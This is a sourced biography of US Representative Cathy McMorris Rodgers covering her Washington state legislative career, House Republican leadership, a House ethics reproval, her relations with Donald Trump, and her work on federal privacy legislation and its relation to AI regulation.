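# Cathy McMorris Rodgers: a professional biography

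## Who is Cathy McMorris Rodgers, and how did she reach Congress?

Cathy McMorris Rodgers (born May 22, 1969) is an American Republican politician who represented Washington's 5th congressional district in the US House of Representatives from January 2005 to January 2025. The district covers the eastern part of the state around Spokane. Before that, she served in the Washington House of Representatives from 1994 and led its Republican minority in 2003. In Congress, she was vice chair of the House Republican Conference from 2009 to 2013 and its chair from 2013 to 2019. She was ranking member of the House Energy and Commerce Committee from 2021 to 2023 and its chair from 2023 to 2025, the first woman to chair it.

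The House Republican Conference is the body of all Republican members of the US House, and its chair runs the party's meetings and messaging. A committee chair is the majority-party member who leads a committee and decides which bills it considers, so in practice a chair can block a bill by not bringing it up. The ranking member is the committee's most senior minority-party member and leads that party's members on the committee. Washington's state legislature has much the same arrangement. The Energy and Commerce Committee is responsible for health care, energy, telecommunications, the internet and consumer protection.

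### From Kettle Falls to Olympia

McMorris, who added Rodgers to her name after marrying in 2006, came from a farming family. Her parents leased cherry and walnut orchards in Washington's Yakima Valley and then spent ten years in British Columbia, according to The Hill's *McMorris 'I wondered whether I would get lost'*, a profile from her second month in Congress. In 1984 the family settled in Kettle Falls, in northeastern Washington, and ran an orchard with a fruit stand. *Cathy McMorris Rodgers*, the Washington State Legislature's record of her service, lists her as working there until 1998, four years after she became a legislator.

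She went from a Christian school in Kettle Falls to Pensacola Christian College in Florida, where she earned a bachelor's degree in pre-law in 1990. The fruit stand and jobs at McDonald's and in housekeeping helped pay for it, and she was the first in her family to finish college. The college was not accredited until 2013, according to The Spokesman-Review's profile *From Kettle Falls to the Capitol*. The college's articles of faith include the creation of the world in six literal days. The newspaper described her religious beliefs as a guide to her politics, especially on marriage and abortion. She earned an executive MBA from the University of Washington in 2002, when she had served eight years in the legislature.

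She entered politics through a family friend, Bob Morton, who hired her soon after her graduation to run his campaign for the state House. After he won, she became his legislative aide in Olympia, the state capital. The Spokesman-Review's *Timeline* dates the campaign to 1991, but the legislature's record lists her on Morton's staff from 1990. When Morton moved to a vacant seat in the state Senate, he encouraged her to seek the House seat he was leaving.

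The county commissioners of the 7th Legislative District, not its voters, chose McMorris Rodgers in January 1994 by 8 votes to 7, when she was 24. She had learned the job by working for Morton and had won his support, though the one-vote margin suggests that neither was decisive. Later that year, at 25, she won the special election to keep the seat.

### The record in the state House

The 7th District covered Ferry, Lincoln, Pend Oreille and Stevens counties and parts of Okanogan and Spokane counties. It was rural and firmly conservative. A Stevens County commissioner told The Spokesman-Review that the ratio of conservatives to liberals was 70 to 30. Mark Schoesler, a Republican who sat beside her in her first term, later summed up her approach by saying that "she voted her district."

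One of her first successes was a bill allowing certain court hearings to take place over closed-circuit television, which spared people in remote counties some delay. Governor Mike Lowry signed it within four months of her arrival. Mike Padden, a fellow Republican, had suggested the idea, but Padden said she did all the work of getting it through both chambers. In 1995 she proposed ending state funding for public art in schools and prisons to save roughly $1 million. The arts community and some Democrats objected. One of those Democrats, Lisa Brown of Spokane, questioned whether the budget was tight enough to require such cuts.

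McMorris became chair of the Commerce and Labor Committee in 1997. In 1999, when the two parties held equal numbers of House seats and shared the committee chairs, she became co-chair of the State Government Committee, a post she still held in 2001. She also chaired the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Committee, which examines how state agencies perform. Alex Wood, a Democrat first elected in 1996, remembered her helping his first bill, on elevator safety, through committee to the House floor.

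Regulation was her most constant theme. She wanted the legislature to take back control over rules that executive agencies wrote. *Cathy Mcmorris (R)*, a candidate summary in The Spokesman-Review, recorded her complaint during one re-election campaign that state agencies had a "gotcha" attitude that had "a wet-blanket effect on people." She argued that people wanted to obey the law and protect the environment, but that fear of the agencies kept them from starting businesses.

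Her health care record was more mixed than either side's advertising later suggested. She sponsored what The Spokesman-Review's *Candidates' differences often subtle* called the "Critical Access Act," which required the state to reimburse rural hospitals for the cost of treating patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. This mattered in her district, where hospitals are few. But she voted against extending health coverage to more children and low-income residents, and Democrats attacked her for it in 2004. She believed health care "is an individual responsibility" and favored tax-free medical savings accounts. The two positions are compatible, since paying rural hospitals properly for existing Medicaid patients does not add anyone to the program.

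Throughout her time in the state legislature, McMorris Rodgers opposed same-sex marriage. In 1997 she co-sponsored a bill to ban it in Washington, one of several marriage bills that gay-rights supporters rallied against that February. In 2004 she voted against adding sexual orientation to the state's anti-discrimination law. Supporters wanted the law to protect gay residents as it already protected other groups, and they succeeded in 2006, after she had left for Congress. She said marriage was between a man and a woman, and during the 2004 campaign she backed President George W. Bush's call for a constitutional amendment defining it that way.

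McMorris also drew criticism for blocking a 2001 bill to replace "Oriental" with "Asian" in state and local laws and official documents. The state Senate passed the bill 49–0 in March (Washington State Legislature, 2002), and it went to the State Government Committee, which McMorris co-chaired. She blocked it after a hearing that the Washington State House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis* (2001) dates to March 21. She said she was reluctant to keep setting up separate definitions of minority groups in statute, and added, "I'd really like to see us get beyond that."

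Supporters of the bill answered that the word was pejorative and that the change mattered for Asian Americans' self-respect. Their case seems stronger on that point, because state law already contained the category and the bill only renamed it.

McMorris soon dropped her opposition. The Senate passed the bill again in February 2002, by 43–4. The Washington State House of Representatives' *House Bill Report ESB 5954* (2002) lists her, by then the ranking minority member, among the seven committee members who recommended an amended version, and the full House approved it 86–6 on March 6. The 2001 text had covered all existing documents, but the amended version was binding only for those enacted after July 1, 2002, and the resulting statute merely urges governments to revise older ones. Perhaps the narrower scope persuaded her, but the bill report does not include her reasons for signing. The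 law contains a finding that the term is "outdated and pejorative."

### Minority leader

Sources give 2001, 2002 or 2003 as the year McMorris became House minority leader, the top Republican post in a chamber Democrats now controlled. The earliest date is almost certainly wrong, because in March 2002 she was still signing committee reports as ranking minority member, not party leader. The legislature's record of her service cites a report in The Olympian from November 23, 2002, headlined "House GOP taps woman as leader." Her colleagues therefore elected her that month, and she took over when the new legislature met in January 2003. That would explain why The Seattle Times' *Legislative leaders' changing of the guard* (January 2004) placed her selection in the previous year.

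She beat two members of the existing leadership for the post, according to WGBH's *Rep. Cathy McMorris Rodgers Is No GOP Bench Warmer* (2014), and replaced Clyde Ballard, who was retiring and nearly twice her age. Her congressional office later described her as the first woman to lead a House caucus of either party in Washington, and the youngest leader since World War II. Wood, the Democrat, thought her appeal to Republicans was fairly obvious: she was young, driven and friendly, and everyone expected her to seek higher office.

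The hardest issue of her year as leader was a tax increase. To fund roads, the transportation bill of 2003 added 5 cents a gallon to the existing 23-cent gas tax until the state had paid off the bonds for a list of projects. It also raised weight fees on heavy trucks by 15 percent and put an extra 0.3 percent sales tax on vehicles. Republicans were split. The Washington State House of Representatives' *House Bill Report ESHB 2231* (2003) shows that the senior Republican on the Transportation Committee opposed the bill, along with seven other members, while the assistant ranking minority member supported it. The House passed a first version 51–46 on April 8 and the final one 60–38 on April 26.

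The Seattle Times editorial page endorsed McMorris for Congress in October 2004 and credited her with overcoming the resistance in her own caucus. This was unusual praise for a politician who campaigned on lower taxes. The bill report gives only vote totals, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the newspaper's account, though nine more members voted for the final bill than for the first version.

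By January 2004 she had resigned as leader to run for Congress, and Richard DeBolt of Chehalis had succeeded her. She kept her seat in the legislature during the campaign.

### The 2004 election

George Nethercutt had represented the 5th District since defeating Tom Foley, the Democratic Speaker of the US House, in 1994. In the summer of 2003 he decided to challenge Senator Patty Murray instead of running again, which left the seat open for the first time in about 60 years. McMorris announced that September that she would run for it.

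Running for Congress meant McMorris Rodgers would give up the chance to become Washington's first female speaker if Republicans won back the state House. She told The Hill that she ran because the federal government now made too many of the decisions affecting the district, on matters such as farm policy, mining rules and the future of Fairchild Air Force Base near Spokane. Two Washington Republicans in Congress, Jennifer Dunn and Doc Hastings, had also suggested that she run.

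Her opponents for the nomination were Larry Sheahan, a state senator, and Shaun Cross, who headed the region's largest law firm. All three wanted to make President Bush's tax cuts permanent, supported the invasion of Iraq, and opposed abortion except to save the mother's life. At one debate they struggled to name any difference between them apart from experience. McMorris had the backing of the state Farm Bureau and former US senator Slade Gorton. Despite the gas tax, she also had the support of the Club for Growth, a national group known for opposing Republicans it considers soft on taxes. In September she took 48 percent of the Republican vote, against just over 29 percent for Sheahan and nearly 23 percent for Cross, as The Spokesman-Review's *McMorris, Barbieri head toward showdown for congressional seat* reported. She also won 42 percent in Spokane County, well outside her home territory.

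The Democrat, Don Barbieri, looked like a stronger opponent than the result suggests. He was chairman of WestCoast Hospitality, a hotel company, and had expanded his family's business from five employees to 5,000. Before the primary he had nearly four times as much cash on hand as the best-funded Republican. Both national parties treated the race as close and paid for attack ads. Republicans accused Barbieri of putting profits before jobs when he merged two Spokane dairies. In the last days of the campaign, he attacked McMorris for being willing to consider replacing the federal income tax with a national sales tax. She accused him of favoring a state income tax, which he denied.

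Critics found her thin on substance. Robert Herold, a political scientist who wrote a column for the Inlander, a Spokane weekly, said he had never seen anyone win "with so vague a grasp of the issues." He said she answered question after question by promising to get people to sit down at the table, even when a panel of editors pressed her about four times for an answer. Herold openly preferred Barbieri. Cara Gardner, an Inlander writer who followed McMorris through a day of campaigning, found her reserved and hard to read but thought her patience in listening was a political strength.

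McMorris won by 179,600 votes to 121,333, or about 60 percent to 40, and became the first woman to hold the seat. According to The Spokesman-Review's *McMorris defeats Barbieri in House race*, she told supporters on election night that the margin surprised her, particularly her strong showing in Spokane County. During the campaign she had called the seat one of the four most competitive in the country.

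Herold concluded that the 5th District was in fact safely Republican, and the election results support his conclusion. Bush carried it with 57 percent of the vote, and McMorris ran about three points ahead of him on the same day. The district covered 11 counties and some 23,000 square miles between the Canadian border and Oregon. Most of it was farm, timber and mining country, and Spokane County was its one large population center.

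## What did she do in the House and its Republican leadership, 2005 to early 2021?

### Into the leadership

McMorris Rodgers held junior party posts from her first term. She represented first-term Republicans on the Steering Committee, which makes committee assignments. She also chaired a task force that held hearings around the country on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. Her congressional office's *Biography* counts her among the team that kept Fairchild Air Force Base off the 2005 list of bases to close. The base's future had been one of her reasons for running. In her second term she co-chaired the bipartisan women's caucus with Lois Capps, a California Democrat.

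House Republicans elected her vice chair of their conference in November 2008, which made her the highest-ranking woman in the party's House leadership. She led its outreach to women and expanded its use of digital media. She also started a contest to get more Republican members onto social media, according to The Spokesman-Review. Her colleagues re-elected her in November 2010, and she gained a seat on the Energy and Commerce Committee around the same time.

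In 2012 she ran for chair of the House Republican Conference against Tom Price of Georgia, who headed the Republican Policy Committee and was the conservatives' favorite. Paul Ryan, who had just lost the election for vice president, endorsed Price. Speaker John Boehner took no public position, but Roll Call's *McMorris Rodgers Wins Republican Conference Chairmanship* (2012) reported that he tacitly backed her. She won on November 14. The party did not release the vote totals.

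The vote came eight days after an election in which women had favored Democrats by 11 points, and The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP gives a top House spot to a woman* (2012) called it a "tense test of gender politics." In an NPR discussion that KAWC (2012) carried, a reporter said party leaders liked the idea of a 43-year-old woman from the West Coast at the front of their press conferences. Her supporters instead pointed to her conservatism and her work as Mitt Romney's liaison to the House. Being a woman probably helped her win, but she had also spent four years in the post directly below.

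The chair's work was mostly messaging and fundraising, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Rep. Cathy McMorris Rodgers on working in the minority*. She raised $17 million in the 2018 election cycle. She gave $9 million of it to other members and candidates and $2.1 million to the party's House campaign arm, The Hill's *McMorris Rodgers won’t run for GOP leadership* reported. In 2015 she formally nominated Ryan for speaker, three years after he had backed her rival.

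Sources rank the post of conference chair third or fourth, and both can be right because the rank depends on whether Republicans control the House. The chair ranks fourth when they do, behind the speaker, the majority leader and the whip, and third when they are in the minority and have no speaker. McMorris Rodgers served all six of her years as chair in the majority, so she ranked fourth among House Republicans. The Spokesman-Review called her the fourth most powerful lawmaker in Congress, which overstates her rank because the Senate has its own leaders.

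### The 2014 address and the health care law

Republican leaders chose her to answer President Barack Obama's State of the Union address on January 28, 2014. She was the first Republican woman in more than a decade to give the official response. Roll Call's *McMorris Rodgers Delivers GOP SOTU Response* (2014) noted that she never said "Obama" or "Obamacare," the usual name for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The article linked this to her wider effort to soften the party's image through more careful language.

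Much of McMorris Rodgers's (2014) speech, *Rebuttal to State of the Union Address*, was about her life: the fruit stand, the job at McDonald's, and her son Cole, who has Down syndrome. She said the country's real problem was "opportunity inequality," not unequal incomes. She also cited a woman in Spokane whose health insurance premiums were rising by nearly $700 a month. She said the health care law was not working, but that "we shouldn't go back to the way things were."

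Roll Call found only one specific legislative goal in the speech, an immigration overhaul. That April she said she would support legal status for undocumented immigrants who were working toward citizenship. She saw a path to a House vote by August, but the House never held one.

Her comments on health care in the same April interview caused more trouble. More than 600,000 Washington residents had obtained coverage through the state's insurance exchange, and journalists at The Spokesman-Review asked whether this meant the Affordable Care Act was here to stay. "Probably," she said. According to the paper's *McMorris Rodgers says ACA likely to stay*, she expected the law's framework to persist and thought reforms should be made within it. She still criticized the law as "one-size-fits-all" and said that the share of enrollees on Medicaid, 85 percent, showed the program was unsustainable.

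Conservative media treated the remark as a surrender. Ben Domenech of The Federalist, an online magazine, took it to mean that Republicans did not expect to beat Hillary Clinton in 2016. Her office told The Washington Times (2014) that the headline misrepresented her and that she would keep fighting for repeal "at every opportunity." But The Spokesman-Review's *Republican right condemns McMorris Rodgers remark on ACA* noted that her staff had not asked for a correction. Nobody recorded the interview, so there is no transcript to check the headline against. She was most likely making a forecast and still wanted repeal. Obama would be in office until 2017 and would veto any repeal, and she had sponsored or cosponsored at least 10 bills in that Congress to change or repeal parts of the law.

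Donald Trump's election in 2016 made repeal of the Affordable Care Act possible. That December she told KNKX that Republicans would probably keep some provisions, including coverage for people with preexisting conditions and letting young adults stay on a parent's plan until 26 (*McMorris Rodgers Expects Congress Could Act Quickly On ACA, Medicare*, 2016). In May 2017 she was the only member from Washington state to vote for the American Health Care Act, which passed the House 217–213.

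The bill would have ended the requirement to buy insurance and cut Medicaid heavily. It would have kept the rule on young adults but let states allow insurers to charge some people with preexisting conditions more. Her December 2016 assurance therefore held only in part. The Senate never passed the bill.

### Hydropower and the ABLE Act

Her main legislative successes in these years were on subjects where the parties were not divided. She wrote the Hydropower Regulatory Efficiency Act with Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat. The House passed it 422–0, according to Power Magazine's *House Unanimously Approves Hydro Bill, Prospects for Passage Are Positive in Senate*, and it became law on August 9, 2013.

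The act dealt with licensing by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which can take more time and money than a small project is worth. It raised the size limit for small plants that could be exempt from licensing from 5 megawatts to 10. It also freed some projects on conduits, the canals and pipes that carry water for purposes such as irrigation. It told the commission to explore a two-year licensing process for adding turbines to existing dams that had none, according to Power Magazine's *President Obama Signs Pivotal Hydropower-Boosting Bills into Law*. This was the kind of deregulation she had favored in Olympia, with Democratic support.

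The ABLE Act (Achieving a Better Life Experience) of 2014 addressed a problem her own family had faced. Her son Cole was born in 2007, and doctors diagnosed Down syndrome three days later. She recalled in The Spokesman-Review's *McMorris Rodgers’ son watches House approve ABLE Act* that the family was advised after his birth to keep all assets out of his name. Supplemental Security Income, the federal benefit for disabled people with little money, generally cut off anyone with more than $2,000 in savings. Medicaid had similar limits in many cases, so saving for a disabled child's future could disqualify the child from both programs.

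The act created tax-free savings accounts that largely avoid this problem. Holders can spend the money on disability-related costs such as housing, transportation, education and health care. Savings of up to $100,000 do not affect Supplemental Security Income, and the account does not count against Medicaid. At first the accounts were open only to people whose disability began before age 26. In January 2026 the limit rose to 46, which was expected to expand access greatly, according to Disability Scoop's *New Year Brings Big Changes For ABLE Accounts* (2025).

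McMorris Rodgers was one of the bill's leading supporters but not its author. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 647* (2013) lists Ander Crenshaw, a Florida Republican, as its sponsor and her among the original cosponsors. Members had proposed versions in every Congress since 2006, and she credited that earlier work. She added a seat in the leadership and a personal case for the bill. NPR's *For Rep. McMorris Rodgers, Aiding Children With Disabilities Is Personal* (2014) reported that she told the House, "For me personally, this bill is about a little boy."

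Cole, then 7, was with her on the House floor when the House passed the ABLE Act 404–17 on December 3, 2014. Congress then merged it with a larger tax bill, which the Senate approved 76–16, according to Special Needs Alliance's *Congress Passes ABLE Act* (2014). The combined bill became law on December 19.

### The ethics case

While she was working on these bills, the Office of Congressional Ethics, an independent body that screens allegations against House members, was reviewing how she ran her offices. It opened the review in August 2013 and sent the case that December to the House Ethics Committee, whose members are representatives. The office's *OCE Referral Regarding Rep. Cathy McMorris Rodgers* (2013) alleged that between 2010 and 2012 she had used official staff and resources for campaigning, paid a consultant for official work with political money, and combined official and campaign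 resources in her race for conference chair.

Her lawyer, Elliot Berke, called the allegations "frivolous" and blamed them on a single former employee, her former communications director Todd Winer, who he said was unhappy at missing out on a larger role. The committee spent more than five years on the case, interviewed 30 witnesses and widened its review to cover 2008 through 2017, although Spokane Public Radio's *McMorris-Rodgers Ethics Probe Probably Closed* (2014) had predicted in March 2014 that the committee would probably not investigate.

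Part of the delay came from Brett O'Donnell, a speech consultant she had hired in 2012. In 2015 he pleaded guilty to lying to ethics investigators in a case about another member of Congress, and he would not testify about McMorris Rodgers until that matter was over.

In December 2019, the House Committee on Ethics published *In the Matter of Allegations Relating to Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers*, which upheld much of the referral. The committee found that staff had done campaign work on official time and in congressional offices, and that official funds had paid for two largely political trips. It also found that consultants had done official work for free or for pay from political funds, which House rules forbid.

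The finding about the leadership race was narrower. The committee found a violation only in what happened after her office learned, in November 2012, that the campaign had to pay to mail an information packet to colleagues. The campaign paid for the printing and postage, but an official employee then spent much of a workday stuffing and labeling the envelopes.

The committee believed McMorris Rodgers probably did not know the full extent of the misuse, and it described her chief of staff, Jeremy Deutsch, as a barrier to her finding out. But it found that she knew about some violations, including a debate rehearsal in her congressional office, and had missed "numerous red flags" about others. It also rejected her claim that only the communications director had misused official resources, and listed at least six other employees who had done so. The Spokesman-Review later wrote that the report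 said she "wasn't directly involved," which understates what the committee found.

The committee voted unanimously to reprove her, a public rebuke less severe than a reprimand or censure by the full House. It ordered her to repay $5,213.12 in staff pay and $2,362.83 in travel costs, a total of $7,575.95, and allowed her to use campaign funds. The committee treated this total as a minimum because her office's records were so poor. It said a harsher penalty might have been appropriate if she had regularly directed the misuse herself.

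The Spokesman-Review's *Ethics panel directs Rep. McMorris Rodgers to pay back Treasury* reports that she disagreed with some findings but took responsibility for the conclusions. She was "particularly satisfied" that the committee had found no evidence that she forced staff to campaign for her. Her office said it had adopted new record-keeping policies. She continued to blame a disgruntled former employee for the investigation. The employee may explain how the case began, but the committee based its findings on many other witnesses and some 66,500 pages of records.

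### The 2018 election and the end of her leadership

Her leadership position became a liability in her district in 2018. It tied her closely to the Republican agenda, and Cook Political Report's *Rating Change* argued that her seat had become less safe as that agenda became less popular. Her opponent was Lisa Brown, the Spokane Democrat who had challenged her arts cuts in the 1990s and had since been majority leader of the state Senate and chancellor of Washington State University's Spokane campus.

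Brown was also well funded, having raised $4.6 million by the end of September to McMorris Rodgers's $5.1 million. According to Ballotpedia's *Washington's 5th Congressional District election, 2018*, both had outraised every previous candidate in the district. In the August primary, which put all candidates on one ballot, McMorris Rodgers led by only about four points. In November she won by 175,422 votes to 144,925, or 54.8 percent to 45.2. It was her closest general election for Congress, though still a comfortable win in a year when Republicans lost the House.

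The next day Liz Cheney of Wyoming announced that she would run for conference chair. Cheney, the daughter of former vice president Dick Cheney, was finishing her first term. "Our message isn't breaking through," she wrote in a letter to colleagues quoted by The Washington Times (2018). Messaging was the chair's main job, so this was a direct criticism of McMorris Rodgers. A day later, McMorris Rodgers announced that she would not seek another term as chair.

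McMorris Rodgers said she wanted "to take a different path this Congress" and focus on committee work. Her spokesman said she wanted to work on health care, rural broadband and energy there. According to a source in Roll Call's *Cathy McMorris Rodgers Not Running for Leadership* (2018), she had hoped to become whip if Republicans kept the House. After they lost it, she would have had to challenge Steve Scalise, the sitting whip, and she did not want to. Allies told Fox News' *GOP Rep. Cathy McMorris Rodgers won't seek leadership position in new Congress* that the chair's job was "thankless" and that a fourth term would not help her.

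A senior Republican aide was blunter, telling The Hill that members were tired of the conference's messaging and that "she would not have beat Liz." Cheney ran unopposed, so no vote tested this claim. But Cheney had the support of top House Republicans, and the timing suggests that her challenge mattered. McMorris Rodgers's stated interest in committee work was also real, and two years later she became the senior Republican on Energy and Commerce.

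### Relations with Donald Trump

McMorris Rodgers endorsed Trump in May 2016, the month his last rivals for the nomination dropped out. That October, after a recording emerged in which he bragged about groping women, she criticized him but said she still planned to vote for him. After the election he considered her for secretary of the interior, whose department manages most federal land, but told her at a meeting in Trump Tower that he had decided not to nominate her.

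McMorris Rodgers usually supported Trump during his presidency but sometimes objected. She opposed his separation of migrant families and his cuts to refugee admissions, and in 2019 she voted against the emergency declaration he was using to fund a border wall. She also often called for civility. After a crowd booed her at a Martin Luther King Jr. Day event in 2017, she began holding "Unity Dinners" for people of different backgrounds. Inlander's *After the Capitol riot and another impeachment* described a contradiction between these appeals and the language of the president she was defending.

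The contradiction became harder to manage after Trump lost the 2020 election. In December she signed a brief supporting a Texas lawsuit in the Supreme Court to block the results in four states Joe Biden had won. She said Trump had "every right to pursue legal recourse." The court refused to hear the case. On January 5, 2021, she said she would object when Congress counted the electoral votes, and cited a claim that Pennsylvania had recorded over 200,000 more votes than voters. Pennsylvania's Department of State had explained a week earlier that the claim relied on a database missing data from several major counties.

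Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol the next day, January 6. McMorris Rodgers called the attack "disgraceful and un-American," urged Trump to condemn it, and voted to certify the results. The Spokesman-Review counted her as one of only two House Republicans who changed their position in this way. She was responding to the violence, not to anything new about the vote.

A week later the House impeached Trump for inciting the riot, and she voted against it. The other two House Republicans from Washington state voted in favor, including Jaime Herrera Beutler, who had once worked for her. McMorris Rodgers said that Trump had shown "a complete lack of leadership," but that the Constitution protected his speech and that the speed of the process suggested a political motive. She also admitted a share of the blame, writing that supporters like her had been "turning a blind eye to arrogant, prideful,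 and bullying behavior."

Beva Miles, a former Republican official in Spokane County, admired her for "taking equal blame," although Miles had wanted her to vote against certification. Marcus Riccelli, a Democratic leader in the state House, thought the admission counted for little against her record and said she had "fanned the flames." Evan McMullin, who had been the conference's chief policy director under her and ran against Trump as an independent in 2016, called her "one of Trump's earliest enablers in Congress." He accused her of pressing other leaders to support Trump for the sake of her own career. "Earliest" is debatable, since some members had endorsed Trump in February 2016, but she endorsed him before Ryan did in June.

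Haley Byrd Wilt, who covered Congress for The Dispatch, a conservative online magazine, said the reversal showed "how phony the whole effort was to begin with." She also thought the reversal might make it slightly easier for McMorris Rodgers than for many of her colleagues to work with Democrats, some of whom were now afraid of Republican members.

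## What did she do as leader of the Energy and Commerce Committee?

### Becoming the committee's leader

McMorris Rodgers had been on the Energy and Commerce Committee since 2011. After giving up her party leadership post, she became the senior Republican on its consumer protection subcommittee, which deals with data privacy. In October 2019, Greg Walden of Oregon, the top Republican on the full committee, announced that he would leave Congress. In December 2020, Republicans chose McMorris Rodgers to succeed him over Michael Burgess of Texas and Bob Latta of Ohio, who both had more seniority on the committee.

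That date probably explains why the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chair Cathy McMorris Rodgers Bids Farewell to Congress* lists her as ranking member from 2020 to 2022. She became ranking member in January 2021 and chair in January 2023, after Republicans won back the House. She was the first woman to chair the committee, which dates from 1795.

McMorris Rodgers spent much of her four years as committee leader trying to pass a national privacy law. The majority party's leaders decide which bills get a vote in the full House, even after a committee approves them, and they stopped the privacy bill twice, first under a Democratic speaker and then under a Republican one.

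### The 2022 privacy bill

The United States has federal privacy laws for particular kinds of data, such as medical and financial records, but none for personal data in general. States began filling the gap in 2018, when California passed its own law. Congress held dozens of hearings over the next five years, but disagreement over preemption blocked a federal standard, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Data Privacy Law Seen as Needed Precursor to AI Regulation*. Generally, Republicans wanted one federal law to replace the state laws, while Democrats wanted a private right of action to let people sue companies, so that enforcement would not depend on government agencies alone.

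McMorris Rodgers negotiated the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) with Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the Democrat who then chaired the committee, and Senator Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican. They published a draft on June 3, 2022. The bill gave each party part of what it wanted. It would have overridden most state privacy laws and let individuals sue over many violations starting two years after it took effect.

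The bill's central rule was data minimization. A company could collect and use personal data only as needed to provide what the customer had asked for, or for permitted purposes such as preventing fraud. A flashlight app, for example, would have had no good reason to record its users' location. Under the usual American practice, the app's maker can collect almost any data that its privacy policy discloses. The bill also prohibited companies from using personal data to discriminate and required large companies to assess their algorithms for possible harm.

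The committee approved the bill 53–2 on July 20, 2022, with California Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán voting against it. In a statement that day, listed in Vote Smart's *Cathy Rodgers' Public Statements on Issue*, McMorris Rodgers said the bill had "the most robust privacy protections in the U.S."

Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, disagreed. On September 1 she said the bill did not guarantee the same protections as her state's law, and she never brought it to a vote. McMorris Rodgers answered the next day that a single national standard was essential. Even if the House had passed the bill, it might still have stalled in the Senate. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee there, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak and could keep it from advancing.

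### Privacy before AI

McMorris Rodgers became chair about a month after ChatGPT's public release, and AI soon competed with privacy for Congress's attention. In September 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer invited technology executives to a closed forum on AI. A week later, in recorded remarks to a conference of privacy professionals, McMorris Rodgers said she feared lawmakers would lose sight of data protection. "It is paramount that we do this before jumping into any AI legislation," she said, according to The Record's *Federal privacy legislation is the ‘foundation for any AI efforts’*.

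Her committee then held a series of AI hearings. The first, on October 18, was about data and privacy. In her opening statement, quoted on the law firm blog Privacy World (2023), she called a national privacy standard the "first step towards a safe and prosperous AI future." She reasoned that "data is the lifeblood of artificial intelligence," so lawmakers should first consider how companies collect data, what they mean to use it for and whether they keep it secure. Later hearings covered energy, communications and health care, and the full committee questioned Biden administration officials on December 13.

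She applied the same argument to medicine. Before the health care hearing in November, she and the health subcommittee's chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, said that AI might help find new treatments. They also said that nobody should collect or share identifiable data to feed AI without the person's consent, and that current law often left such data unprotected, according to Vote Smart's *Chairs Rodgers and Guthrie Announce Subcommittee Hearing on AI*.

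She also made an economic case for a single standard, which she thought would help American companies stay ahead of China at a time when developers faced a growing number of state laws. In December she told Axios (2023) that a privacy standard was "foundational to cement American AI leadership." But she was wary of broad AI rules and criticized "unilateral, one-size-fits-all regulations." President Biden had issued a sweeping executive order on AI five weeks earlier.

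Many people outside her party also wanted privacy legislation to come first. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called a privacy law "a foundational pillar of AI governance" in *Consumer Privacy Should Be Featured at the Hearing on Safeguarding Data* (2023). Pallone called it the "bedrock" of AI regulation but said it should include both data minimization and "algorithmic accountability principles" in *Pallone Opening Remarks at Hearing with Biden Administration Officials* (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2023). The algorithmic accountability condition became a problem in 2024.

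#### What a privacy law would do about AI

Data minimization would limit what AI developers could do with their customers' information. A company that runs a messaging service needs to process messages to deliver them, but it does not need to train an unrelated AI model on them. Under the ADPPA, it would have needed a permitted purpose for that training. The permitted purposes included internal research to improve the product for which the company had collected the data, so the rule would have allowed some training. Customers could also have asked the company to delete their data.

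The limits would have been much weaker for data from the open internet, because the ADPPA did not cover publicly available information, including most of what people post on websites open to everyone. Developers of large models mostly rely on data copied from the internet, which has often included personal information, according to *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a committee staff memo for the December hearing. The ADPPA would therefore have done little about the main source of training data for chatbots like ChatGPT.

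The same memo listed other AI risks that have little to do with personal data. Attackers could use AI against the power grid, and callers could use it to imitate human voices in mass robocalls. Developers had also copied protected intellectual property into training sets. A privacy law would not require developers to test whether a model is dangerous, or stop people from misusing a model trained on lawfully obtained data.

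Discrimination is harder to address, because a ban on collecting unnecessary data does not stop an employer from using a biased hiring system on applications it legitimately needs. The ADPPA addressed this through its civil rights provisions and algorithm assessments. LaCasse reported in *US House subcommittee dives into privacy, AI legislative recommendations* that witnesses at the October hearing disagreed about who should carry out such assessments. Victoria Espinel, who leads a software industry group, supported requiring them for high-risk systems but said there were no agreed standards for outside auditors. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, worried about companies "grading their own homework."

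Kak thought that the ADPPA's protections and regulators' existing powers could provide an adequate baseline without a separate AI law. Jon Leibowitz, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, agreed that privacy should come first but said Congress would still need an AI law eventually. Leibowitz's view fits the risks in the staff memo better. The hearings gave good support to McMorris Rodgers's claim that AI regulation needs privacy rules, but less to delaying AI legislation, since Congress could have worked on AI fraud or security at the same time. Putting privacy first also meant that AI legislation could stall if the privacy bill did.

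### The American Privacy Rights Act

On April 7, 2024, two months after announcing that she would not run again, McMorris Rodgers published a draft of a new privacy bill with Cantwell. The American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) kept the 2022 bill's data minimization and preemption. It dropped the two-year wait before individuals could sue and restricted companies' use of forced arbitration, which keeps disputes out of court. These changes addressed much of Cantwell's criticism of the earlier bill. The draft also let people opt out of having an algorithm make important decisions about them, such as those on housing or employment.

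The privacy subcommittee approved a revised draft on May 23. McMorris Rodgers told members that personal identity was "at the very core of what makes us human" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chair Rodgers Opening Remarks at Innovation, Data, and Commerce Subcommittee Markup*, 2024). She published a third version with Pallone's agreement on June 20 and scheduled a full committee markup for June 27. The bill received its number, H.R. 8818, two days before the scheduled markup, according to the law firm Hunton (2024).

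Five minutes before the markup was due to start, as members were filing into the room, a Republican aide announced that it was cancelled. A reporter who was there for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described Eshoo's shock and the frustration of Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican.

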